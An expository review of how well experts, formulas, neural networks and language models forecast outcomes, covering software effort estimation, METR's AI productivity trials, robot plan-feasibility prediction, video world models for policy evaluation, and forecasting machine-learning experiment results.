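Most software companies rely on experienced staff, rather than formal models, to estimate how much work a project will take. *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) reviewed sixteen studies that compared the two methods. The experts were more accurate on average in ten studies and the models in six.

Doing better in ten of sixteen studies is weak evidence for the experts, since a fair coin gives at least ten heads in sixteen tosses 23% of the time. In the twelve studies that reported average relative errors, the weighted average was 99% for experts and 107% for models. When Jørgensen removed one laboratory study with extreme errors, both fell to 78%. Among the six studies of real projects, experts did better in three and models in three. It is surprising that the models did no better than experts overall, because simple formulas had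 matched or beaten expert judgement in many studies in medicine and psychology since the 1950s.

In the laboratory study that Jørgensen removed, five professionals and two models estimated the effort for ten finished projects, and accuracy depended heavily on who or what made the estimate. The best professional had an average error of 32%, and the worst, whose experience was with military software, had an average error of 1,107%. COCOMO, one of the two models, had an average error of 758%.

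Jørgensen identified two conditions that seem to determine whether models or experts estimate more accurately. The first is whether the model was fitted to the organisation that uses it. Models with little or no local adjustment were less accurate than the average expert in four studies and more accurate in one. Models built from the organisation's own data, or from very similar projects, were more accurate in four studies and less accurate in two. Other studies had mixed results. The second condition is whether the experts have information that isn't in the model's inputs. Experts who had only those inputs had an average error of 157%, compared with 36% for experts with more information. The tasks in the two groups of studies may have differed in difficulty, but the gap is very large.

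Jørgensen and Boehm took opposite sides in a published debate, *Software Development Effort Estimation*, although both favour combining formulas with judgement. Jørgensen argued that the relation between a project's size and the effort it takes varies between organisations and changes over time, so no general formula can be accurate for long. A formula also leaves out highly specific facts. If the project leader is in a serious conflict with the best programmer, everyone in the office knows the project will suffer, but nobody can enter the conflict into the formula except as another judgement.

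Boehm replied that COCOMO's ratings of staff include how well a team cooperates. Many of the unfavourable tests had used only Basic COCOMO, or had counted lines and working hours by different rules, which in one case changed the figures by a factor of three. Boehm also doubted that experts do so well outside experiments, since one analysis of 50 completed projects found only four whose estimates were within 10% of the actual result. He added that a manager's wish for a smaller number doesn't change a formula's output. Jørgensen answered that the manager can pressure the people who supply the inputs.

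The evidence doesn't justify dismissing either expert judgment or models. In the four studies that combined expert and model estimates, the combination was about as accurate as the best single method. Boehm advised companies to keep every estimate and compare it with the result, because they can't learn from estimates they throw away. He had once expected this feedback to make estimators ever more accurate, but gave up that hope because software development changes too fast.

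### Overruns and narrow ranges

To correct for optimism, estimators need to know how large it usually is. Moløkken and Jørgensen examined ten surveys in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* and concluded that 60 to 80% of software projects exceed their budget or schedule, with average overruns of 30 to 40%. The best-known figure, an average cost overrun of 89%, comes from the consultancy Standish Group's 1994 *Chaos Report*. An estimate of 100 days would become 130 to 140 days if adjusted by the review's averages, and 189 days if adjusted by Standish's.

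There are good reasons to prefer the lower figure. The Standish Group refused to explain how it had selected its projects, calling the details business secrets. Its questionnaire also seemed to let respondents record an under-budget project only as an overrun of less than 20%. Jørgensen later added, in IEEE Software's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, that the early sample probably contained too many troubled projects. However, none of the ten surveys used a random sample, so the lower figure is also approximate.

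Overruns are common where companies compete on price, but Jørgensen found no tendency toward overruns in software that companies develop for themselves. A client who chooses the lowest bid often chooses the bidder who most underestimated the cost. Similarly, anyone who compares many plans and keeps the one with the best forecast can end up with the plan whose forecast was most overoptimistic.

People also misjudge their own uncertainty. When software professionals give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true effort, that range contains it only 60 to 70% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky reported an even larger gap for general-knowledge questions, where the answer typically fell outside people's 98% ranges more than a quarter of the time. But weather forecasters' ranges for the next day's temperature were about right, probably because they make the same kind of forecast every day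 and soon see the result.

Telling people to widen their ranges does little good. Jørgensen recommends calculating the range from the errors in past estimates. Suppose that in 90% of a company's earlier projects the actual effort was between 0.8 and 2.1 times the estimate. The range for the COCOMO example's estimate of 26.9 person-months would then be 22 to 56 person-months.

### Language models as estimators

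Many software teams now estimate in story points, a unit with no fixed length. A team might give a simple correction one point and a new feature eight. *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models* (Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict the points from each work item's title and description. It tested four models, two of them small, cheap versions, on data from 16 software projects. For comparison, a conventional neural network trained on 80% of a project's items reached an average correlation of 0.32 with the developers' points.

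| Model | Correlation, no examples | Correlation, five examples | Pairwise accuracy, items scored separately | Pairwise accuracy, items compared directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 74% | 63% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.25 | 0.32 | 66% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.24 | 0.32 | 59% | 56% |

The two larger of the four language models beat the neural network without seeing any of the project's past estimates. All four improved when given five examples chosen to cover the project's whole range of points. They did better at putting a number on each item than at saying which of two was bigger, although people generally find the comparison easier.

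These results show how closely the predictions matched the developers' own estimates. The developers assigned the points before doing the work, and Shetty and colleagues had no measurements of how long the work took. A model that reproduced the developers' estimates perfectly would also reproduce their optimism.

### Predicting difficulty and predicting the effect of an aid

A forecaster can be good at predicting which tasks will take long and still be wrong about what would shorten them. The clearest evidence comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as errors to fix, and forecast how long each would take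 with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free not to use AI.

The programmers, who were paid $150 an hour, completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterward, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts, who could earn money for accurately forecasting the trial's result, did worse. On average, 34 economists forecast a saving of 39%, and 54 machine-learning specialists forecast 38%.

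Yet the same programmers forecast the length of individual tasks fairly well. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without. Becker and colleagues used these forecasts to adjust for task difficulty. The tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly harder, and the adjustment reduced the difference in time from 34% to 19%.

Both results can be true. Suppose AI makes every task take 19% longer and a programmer expects it to make every task take 24% less time.

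| Task | Minutes without AI | Forecast with AI | Actual with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 23 | 36 |
| B | 60 | 46 | 71 |
| C | 120 | 91 | 143 |
| D | 240 | 182 | 286 |

Apart from rounding, the correlation between the last two columns is exactly 1, because the tasks keep their relative lengths. Yet the forecast of AI's effect has the wrong sign for every task. Nobody can check that forecast on a single task, because a programmer who has done the task once can't repeat it as if it were new. People therefore learn from experience which tasks are hard much more readily than they learn what effect an aid has.

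Whether a plan succeeds depends partly on how hard the question is. A critic that scores plans could learn which questions people find hard, give every plan for those questions a low score, and seem accurate over a large collection of plans. But if it gave all the plans for one question the same score, its scores would not show which was better. The training algorithm GRPO compares each response with others to the same question, so any part of the critic's score that depends only on the question cancels out. A fair test of a critic for training therefore has to compare plans for the same question.

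Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. The programmers knew their projects better than the AI did, and the projects were large, with over a million lines of code on average. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often had to clean up those they accepted. Overconfidence in AI may also have slowed them, since they could have stopped using the tools if they had noticed the slowdown. The researchers warned against applying the result to small new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

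### The later measurements

The slowdown is no longer a good description of AI's effect on programmers. A second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools, covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Allowing AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer), and by an estimated 4% for the 47 newcomers (from 15% shorter to 9% longer).

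METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More programmers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The experiment was therefore missing many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Researchers who test people with and without an AI's plans could lose participants and tasks in the same way once people depend on the plans.

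Asking people how much faster they work is easier than measuring it. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The survey did not measure working times, so these answers could not be checked against them. METR's staff, who were more familiar with the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

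## Learning to predict success from robot attempts

Unlike a programmer, a robot can attempt the same task repeatedly as if it were new. If the task is to move a cup, someone can put the cup back and have the same robot try again with the same software. Robots can therefore supply many attempts by a single executor, each with a recorded outcome. Many roboticists conclude that a neural network can learn to predict success from enough of these attempts, provided that they include failures. A planning model requires someone to write down why attempts fail, but this approach does not.

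### Valid plans that the robot can't carry out

Robots that move objects often plan on two levels, a method called task and motion planning. A task planner chooses a sequence of actions, such as opening the fridge, picking up the tomato and putting it inside. A motion planner then looks for joint movements that carry out the sequence without hitting anything. The task planner works with facts such as "the tomato is on the table" and ignores shapes and distances, so most of the sequences it proposes are physically impossible.

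In *Deep Visual Reasoning*, Driess, Ha and Toussaint (2020) describe a table with two robot arms. A yellow box has to go on a red spot, but a blue box is already there, and the only arm that can reach the spot can't reach the yellow box. The arms have to clear the spot and pass the yellow box between them, which works only if the box is large enough for both grippers. With two boxes on the table, 51,200 sequences of six actions would reach the goal if every action were physically possible, and with five boxes, 482,816 would. Testing them all would take far too long, especially since a motion planner takes longer to establish that a sequence is impossible than to find a motion for a possible one.

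Driess and colleagues trained a network to pick out promising action sequences. Its inputs are the goal, the proposed actions and a depth image of the scene before anything moves, with the objects involved in each action marked. For each action in the sequence, the network estimates the probability that the actions so far can be extended into a feasible plan that reaches the goal.

The training labels came from a motion planner, which tested sequences in simulated scenes with two boxes each. It found motions for 102,566 sequences and none for 2,741,573. A network that always predicted "infeasible" would have been right in 96% of cases without identifying a single feasible sequence. Driess and colleagues therefore labelled individual steps. When an infeasible sequence began with the same steps as a feasible one, they labelled those steps as promising, which raised the share of positive labels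 to about 19%.

In new scenes, the network made planning 46 times faster for plans of four actions, 100 times faster for five and 705 times faster for six (all medians). The ordinary search ran out of time in 132 of 2,705 scenes, and the search with the network ran out in three. The network also worked in scenes with more than two objects, although none of its training scenes had more than two.

Two years later, *Sequence-Based Plan Feasibility Prediction for Efficient Task and Motion Planning* (Yang, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) described a transformer trained to predict whether a whole candidate plan is feasible. An early step can depend on a later one. For example, the robot may have to open one fridge door or two, depending on how much it will put inside. The transformer receives the plan, the goal, the starting facts and images of the objects from up to six simulated cameras. A task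 planner proposes a batch of plans, and the motion planner tries them in order of their predicted probability, skipping any below 50%. This cut planning time by 80% on small problems with fridges and by 10% to 50% in larger kitchens, after training on only 150 to 600 problems of each kind.

The labels were imperfect because proving a plan infeasible can take an impractical amount of computing. Yang and colleagues counted a plan as feasible if the planner found a motion within a time limit. Both networks learned to predict what a motion planner would find, which is easier than predicting whether a real gripper will drop an object. These labels require only computing time, so Driess and colleagues could collect 2.8 million of them.

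Wrong predictions also did little harm, because the motion planner checks every plan before the robot moves. A plan that wrongly looks promising wastes only some computing time. A feasible plan with a low score is a bigger problem, because the planner may never try it. Driess and colleagues' search guards against this by lowering its threshold until it has tried every sequence up to a maximum length. A critic that replaced execution feedback in alignment training would have no similar check on its predictions, so its errors would go straight into the reward.

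### Usefulness multiplied by the chance of success

A feasible action can still be the wrong one for the request. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built a system called SayCan for a kitchen robot that takes requests in ordinary language. The robot has a repertoire of practised skills, such as "pick up the sponge". A language model can tell that a sponge helps with a spill, but it has no information about whether a sponge is within reach. SayCan therefore scores each skill by multiplying two probabilities:

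$$\text{score} = P(\text{useful next step} \mid \text{instruction}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{current state}).$$

The first probability comes from the language model and measures how likely the skill's description is as the next step in an answer to the request. The second comes from a value function, which Ahn and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if at least two of three people who watched the video judged it a success, and 0 otherwise. Because the reward is either 1 or 0, the expected reward equals the probability of success.

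In an invented example, somebody tells the robot "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while no sponge is in view.

| Skill | Useful next step | Will succeed here | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

Picking up the sponge gets the highest score from the language model, and going to the table gets the highest from the value function. The system selects "find a sponge" because it has the highest product of the two scores. Once the robot has found a sponge, the system recalculates the scores, and picking it up now has a good chance of success. The process repeats until "done" gets the highest combined score. Ahn and colleagues tested the robot on 101 tasks and report that taking the chance of success into account nearly doubled its performance.

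The rule assumes that a failed skill doesn't help, and that a successful one helps with exactly the probability the language model gives. It can also favour easy skills over more useful ones. A skill with a usefulness of 0.30 and a 50% chance of success scores 0.15, which is lower than the 0.19 for a skill with a usefulness of 0.20 and a 95% chance. The value function covers only the next skill, so the robot could successfully put the sponge down somewhere it can't reach afterwards. A predictor of whole plans might detect that mistake.

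### From a first image to a verdict

A video world model can show how an attempt would go wrong, which a probability of success can't. It generates a video of what the robot's cameras would record if the robot made certain movements. Roboticists use such models to test policies, which are programs that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. A policy computes movements during the attempt instead of following a fixed plan, but the forecasting problem is much the same.

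Tests on real robots are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) cites a project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials. Conventional physics simulators are an alternative, but according to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin et al., 2026), they need expensive preparation and struggle with soft objects such as cloth.

A test in a world model starts from a real image of the scene. The policy proposes a short series of movements, and the world model generates the images that would follow. The policy then receives these images as if they were real and proposes its next movements. In the tests that Ma and colleagues studied, a complete attempt took about 20 to 30 rounds. At the end, a person or an AI model that can interpret video judges from the generated images whether the robot succeeded. The share of attempts judged successful is the policy's predicted success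 rate.

Since each generated image feeds into the next round, small errors grow. Ma and colleagues found that several general-purpose video models started convincingly, but within 40 seconds the viewpoint drifted or objects lost their identity. They conclude that a good evaluator has to follow the robot's actions faithfully for a long time, and that realistic short clips are poor evidence that a model can do this.

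The final verdict can also be wrong. Ma and colleagues trained an AI judge to rate generated videos from 0 to 3, where 0 and 1 mean the video shows the wrong outcome and 2 and 3 mean it shows the right one. The judge's rating matched people's on 88% of more than 5,000 videos and was within one point on 99%. But a one-point difference reverses the verdict when one rating is 1 and the other is 2.

### Ranking policies and predicting single attempts

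World models can still rank policies accurately. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested its world model, HF-WM, on six policies that had each completed the same 90 sessions on real robots. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the videos HF-WM generated. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983, and the average error was 2.4 percentage points. HF-WM never ranked a worse policy above a better one, although it predicted a tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success.

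With only six policies, a conventional 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about 0.84 to above 0.99. The test was also easier than a pure forecast, because HF-WM received the first image and the policy's actions for the session, which appear to come from the real run. A policy that misses a cup may reach for it again, so the recorded movements can reveal what happened.

Other researchers let the policy react to the generated images, as it must when nobody has run the real test. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reported a correlation of 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task, and *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.877 over 18 policies. Forecasts this good could replace many real trials for somebody choosing which policy to install on a robot.

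But a predicted success rate can be right even when the predictions for individual sessions are wrong, because opposite errors cancel out. If a policy succeeds in 45 of 90 sessions and the world model predicts success in only the other 45, the predicted rate is exactly right but every individual prediction is wrong. Likewise, a forecaster who knew how often each policy usually succeeds could guess each session's outcome at random, using those rates, and still achieve a high correlation between predicted and actual success rates across policies.

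*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes results for single attempts, which show how much prediction errors can cancel out. Its world model, also called DreamTrue, generated videos predicting how 240 attempts by four policies at three two-armed tasks would go, and people judged the videos. The attempts themselves took place in a physics simulator.

| | Attempt succeeded | Attempt failed |
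|---|---|---|
| Video shows success | 85 | 12 |
| Video shows failure | 11 | 132 |

The videos show 97 successes and there were actually 96, so the overall success rate is off by only 0.4 percentage points. But 23 of the 240 verdicts (9.6%) are wrong. The videos would still show 97 successes if the model had wrongly predicted 50 successes and 49 failures.

An accuracy of 90% is still impressive, since predicting failure every time would have been right only 60% of the time. But part of that accuracy may come from recognising which tasks are hard and which policies are weak, just as METR's programmers could forecast which tasks would take long. The 90% figure doesn't measure how well the model can tell a good attempt from a bad one by the same policy at the same task. DreamTrue also had the complete recorded movements.

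Training with GRPO depends on that kind of distinction. Tu and colleagues came closest to testing it when they had a policy propose four possible next movements at a time and used HF-WM's predictions and a separate scoring model to choose one. The success rate on 90 simulated tasks rose from 27.8% to 30.0%. The gain is small for a model that ranks whole policies almost perfectly, though the four options may often have been about equally good.

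### Successes that never happened

A common mistake in world models' generated videos is that an object rises even though the gripper closed beside it and missed. Yin and colleagues call this "hallucinated success" and found it to be the most common failure of the models they used for comparison, which they had trained on recordings of people operating the robot. People who demonstrate a task mostly record successes, so a network trained on these recordings gets many examples of an object rising after the gripper closes and few examples of a miss.

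Tu and colleagues found that when a world model also receives the instruction as text, the video may show what the text describes instead of what the robot's movements would cause. They therefore replaced every robot instruction with the sentence "A robot performs a manipulation task."

False successes inflate the predicted success rates of the worst policies most, because those policies fail most often. Wang and colleagues measured the effect by training ProWorld with and without simulated failures. According to the lines they fitted to the results, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would get a predicted rate of 26% without the failures and 19% with them, which is still nearly double the real rate. The correlation barely reflected this improvement, rising from 0.93 to 0.95. Overestimates are especially harmful if someone searches for plans that the world model scores highly.

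The most direct remedy is to record more real failures. Yin and colleagues had an AI model look at the table and propose tasks in varied wording, which the robot then attempted, often clumsily, for up to eight hours without supervision. They trained one world model on six hours of this "play" and another on six hours of human demonstrations. The two models were about equally accurate for successful attempts. For missed grasps, the model trained on play generated images closer to the real ones, scoring 0.066 on a standard measure of visual difference, compared with 0.080 for the model trained on demonstrations.

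Variety in the training data wasn't enough on its own. Yin and colleagues also recorded people playing freely with the objects by remote control, and the model trained on these recordings gave the worst forecasts of all. They suggest that human play differs too much from what policies do. If they are right, a critic must be trained on failures like those of the executor whose success it will predict.

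Another remedy is to invent failures. Tu and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, altered the movements in recorded attempts so that the robot would miss the object or let go of it. Nobody had filmed the results, so the world model had no correct video to imitate, and both teams instead rewarded it for videos that looked physically plausible. Before this training, HF-WM could show a cup hanging in the air after the gripper opened. Afterwards, it showed the cup falling.

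Li and colleagues had human annotators check about 45,000 videos for defects, such as an object that rises after a missed grasp, and trained a reward model to detect them. Training on the reward model's scores reduced the share of DreamTrue's videos with implausible interactions from 48% to 6% on 160 test cases with altered movements.

They also found that DreamTrue predicted success rates more accurately than Ctrl-World, an earlier world model. Averaged over 24 combinations of task, policy and setting, the error was 7.1 percentage points for DreamTrue and 12.9 for Ctrl-World. Most of the difference came from false successes. Of 144 failed attempts, Ctrl-World showed 26 as successes and DreamTrue showed 12. The numbers of false failures were similar, at 13 for Ctrl-World and 11 for DreamTrue. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from training on invented failures,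 because the two models differ in other ways. DreamTrue's training data also included recordings from the simulator used in the test.

Rewarding plausibility can remove only visible errors. If a gripper catches a cup by its rim, a video of the cup slipping may look as realistic as one of the grip holding. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model may reward physically wrong videos when the camera's view is blocked. To learn whether such a grip holds, a model needs recordings of robots trying it.

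## Forecasting machine-learning experiments before running them

Machine-learning researchers face the same trade-off as roboticists, but a single trial can cost far more. Testing one idea for improving a language model can take days of computing on expensive chips, and an AI agent can propose hundreds of ideas in that time. Each idea is a change to the data, the code or the training procedure, meant to raise a score on a benchmark (a standard test). Researchers who want to forecast the results argue that a language model is trained on more papers than any person could read, and may therefore be better at predicting what works. Anyone can check this claim by comparing the model's forecasts with the scores from the experiments.

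### Expert ratings before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared experts' ratings of research ideas before and after other experts had carried them out. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by human researchers and 24 by an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers in an earlier study had rated the written ideas on scales from 1 to 10. Each of 43 researchers then received a random idea on a topic they knew, spent 103 hours on average running the experiments, and wrote a short paper. Another 58 reviewers rated the papers without knowing who or what had proposed the ideas.

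| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the experiments, the AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four scales, by a statistically significant margin. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher on all four, but none of the differences is significant if each idea counts as one data point. Most become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but that treats four or five reviews of the same paper as independent evidence. The firmest result is that the AI's scores fell significantly more than the human scores on every scale, so the first reviewers had overrated the AI's ideas relative to the human ones. A reward model trained on the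 first ratings would have learned a preference for the AI's ideas that the experiments didn't support.

The early ratings were also little help in picking good ideas within each group. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for the AI's ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. With about 20 ideas in a group, chance can plausibly explain any correlation below roughly 0.4, and differences in taste between reviewers lower the measured correlation further. The reviewers could therefore have had a modest ability to predict effectiveness that these results didn't reveal.

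The reviewers' comments suggest why the ratings fell. When they had only the written ideas, many reviewers assumed the method would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did. Once they had results, they marked ideas down for weak performance, missing comparisons and high computing costs. The researchers who carried out the ideas made about three changes to each, mostly to details such as which data to use. One of the AI's ideas called for a dataset that doesn't exist. Six others proposed having people evaluate the results. The researchers used automatic scoring instead to save money, but Si and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they left those six out.

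### Picking the better of two ideas

A rating out of ten reflects an idea's novelty and the rater's taste as well as its chance of success. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked only which of two ideas would do better on a given set of benchmarks. They collected ideas and results from conference papers, using 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the training cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

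GPT-4.1 picked the better idea in 51.9% of the test pairs, even when a program found and summarised related papers for it. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 did about as well or slightly better. After fine-tuning (further training) on the 6,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 reached 77.0%.

Wen and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times, so the score expected from chance depends on how the guesses are made. Random guessing would average 50% if the guess stayed the same in both orders, but 25% if each order got a new guess. A model that chose the same idea in both orders for 70% of the pairs, and was right about 74% of those, would score 52%. The untuned models may therefore have been better at picking the better idea than their scores suggest.

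Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts and had five judge each of 45 pairs in their own area. The experts' majority vote was right about 22 pairs (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system was right about 29 (64.4%). The most demanding test used unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for the project on AI-generated ideas, each paired with an existing method. The system was right about 21 of 33 pairs, and random guessing would do at least as well 8% of the time. These small tests suggest that the system has some ability to predict how new ideas will turn out, but probably less than 77% accuracy implies.

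*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, May 2026) showed that a much smaller model can learn the task. The paper's 11,488 pairs of ideas came from public leaderboards, where many methods compete on the same benchmark. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters judged 77.1% of the test pairs correctly under the same two-order rule, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. But all the pairs came from language tasks, and the larger leaderboards supplied ideas for both training and testing, so the small model had often seen other entries from the same leaderboard.

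The small model's 16-point lead over GPT-5 disappeared in other fields. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, the small model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. These pairs may have been harder, since Mule and colleagues hadn't removed near ties, but that doesn't explain the loss of the lead. Another version of the small model, trained to give reasons, reached 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test pairs, but its reasons were often superficial. For example, it would call an idea better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

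### Forecasting the size of a change

By October 2026, the strongest models could make useful forecasts without fine-tuning. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three language models propose 288 changes to working programs for eight data-science competitions, including ones to identify dog breeds and predict taxi fares. Each model also made the changes it proposed and trained the resulting systems. One change, averaging the predictions of two systems instead of using one, cut the error score from 0.432 to 0.361.

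Five models then forecast the new score from the existing code, its score, the idea and the exact code change. Bansal and colleagues analysed 269 ideas after excluding failed runs and unusable forecasts. They expressed both forecast and actual changes in score in standard deviations of the actual changes on the same task. The $R^2$ in the table is the squared correlation between forecast and actual changes. The slope is how much the forecast change rises, on average, when the actual change rises by one standard deviation.

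| Model | $R^2$ | Right direction | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

The accuracy figures for predicting direction should be compared with a baseline. To get a wide spread of outcomes, Bansal and colleagues asked for ideas that would improve the score in half the cases and plausible ideas that would worsen it in the other half. The forecasters didn't know which request had produced each idea. Based on the study's success rates, someone who did know, and assumed that every idea would have its intended effect, would have been right up to about 74% of the time. Opus 5.5 beat that by a reasonable margin and GPT-6 Astra only just did. A forecaster could therefore reach much of this accuracy by recognising which ideas were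 meant to fail, without predicting anything subtle.

All five slopes are below 1, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. An actual improvement of 2 standard deviations, for example, corresponds to a forecast of about 1.2 from Opus 5.5. But any sensible forecaster who is uncertain will have a slope below 1, for the same reason that Kahneman and Tversky's publisher should move an estimate of sales towards the average. What matters to someone using a forecast is the reverse relation, which is how large the actual change tends to be for a given forecast. If $b$ is the slope in the table, the reverse slope is

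$$\frac{R^2}{b} = \frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.80.$$

When Opus 5.5 forecasts a change of 1 standard deviation, the actual change averages about 0.8 standard deviations, so by this measure its forecasts are slightly too large. The same calculation gives between 0.6 and 0.75 for the other four models.

More reasoning improved the forecasts of the three strongest models. The $R^2$ of Opus 5.5, for instance, rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. The models also did not favour their own ideas, which eases one concern about using the same model to write plans and score them.

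### What a forecast is worth when choosing

An agent with many ideas and little computing time would run the idea with the best forecast. Under a simple rule from Bansal and colleagues, that idea's gain over the average idea is, on average, $\sqrt{R^2}$ times the best idea's gain over the average idea.

The rule follows from one assumption, that forecasts and actual gains have a joint Gaussian distribution (each is bell-shaped, and a straight line with even scatter relates them). Let $f$ be an idea's forecast and $g$ its actual gain, both measured from their averages in standard deviations. Their correlation is $\rho = \sqrt{R^2}$, and

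$$g = \rho f + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an error that averages zero whatever the forecast is. Now suppose the agent has $n$ ideas, and let $m_n$ be the expected highest value among $n$ independent draws from a standard bell curve. The highest forecast averages $m_n$. Since the error averages zero, the gain of the idea with that forecast averages $\rho\, m_n$. The gain of the best idea averages $m_n$, so the ratio is $\rho$. With 16 ideas, $m_n$ is about 1.77. For Opus 5.5, $\rho$ is 0.7, so its favourite would be about 1.24 standard deviations better than the average idea, while the best idea would be 1.77 better.

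Most of the ideas barely changed the score and a few changed it a great deal, so a forecaster's value depends heavily on recognising those few. One task was to predict which requests for free pizza succeed, and one idea was to use a data column that sometimes names the person who gave the pizza. This improved the score by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 had forecast an improvement of 2.96, and Kimi K3 had forecast a slight decline. But Opus 5.5 also forecast that a change to the dog-breed program would lower the score by 1.29, when it actually raised the score by 1.00.

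The overall $R^2$ also pools eight tasks, whereas an agent chooses among ideas for one task. Opus 5.5's $R^2$ was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, so by the rule, the idea it rated highest would yield 97% and 62% of the best idea's gain, respectively. GPT-6 Astra's $R^2$ was 0.02 for classifying leaves, so the idea it rated highest would yield only 14%. An agent would also try to propose only good ideas, so the outcomes would vary less than in this dataset, which would probably lower the correlation.

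### Past results against a stronger model

The forecasters in that study had no results from earlier experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such results help. The team assembled 2,653 records of experiments from nine research settings, each a particular model with a particular training or testing procedure. The experiments had used nearly 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Each record describes a change and its effect. A language model, usually Claude Opus 5, read a collection of records and then forecast the effects of changes it hadn't seen.

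The forecasts were scored by rank correlation, which compares only the order of forecasts and results. Across five settings, records from the same setting raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test on five settings, records from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73. All five settings in that test involved training small language models from scratch, so the result doesn't show that experience carries over between very different kinds of research.

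In one setting, Wang and colleagues compared the benefit of records with that of a better forecaster. Without records, the rank correlations of 13 language models ranged from −0.36 to 0.62. With records, they ranged from 0.64 to 0.90, so the weakest model with records scored slightly higher than the strongest without them. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest added only 0.04 to its correlation, while giving it records at the lowest level added 0.28.

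Simple statistical methods improved less with the same records. One method forecasts the effect of a new change from the results of the most similar past changes. Versions of a training method called Muon had helped in most of the other settings, so the statistical method forecast that another version would improve the score by 0.018 in a setting called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change worsened the score by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, had forecast that the score would worsen by 0.035.

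Wang and colleagues tested whether better forecasts lead to better choices by having each forecaster select three of 16 candidates. They then calculated the regret, which is the difference in score between the best candidate available and the best one selected. Giving Opus 5 records from other settings cut its average regret by 52%, from 0.0025 to 0.0012. The absolute reduction was small because the forecasts were already good without records (random selection had an average regret of 0.0111). Repeating the standard training run in these settings, changing only the random starting point, gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.0034 to 0.0057. That is larger than Opus 5's average regret with or without records, so the "best" candidate may have ranked first by luck.

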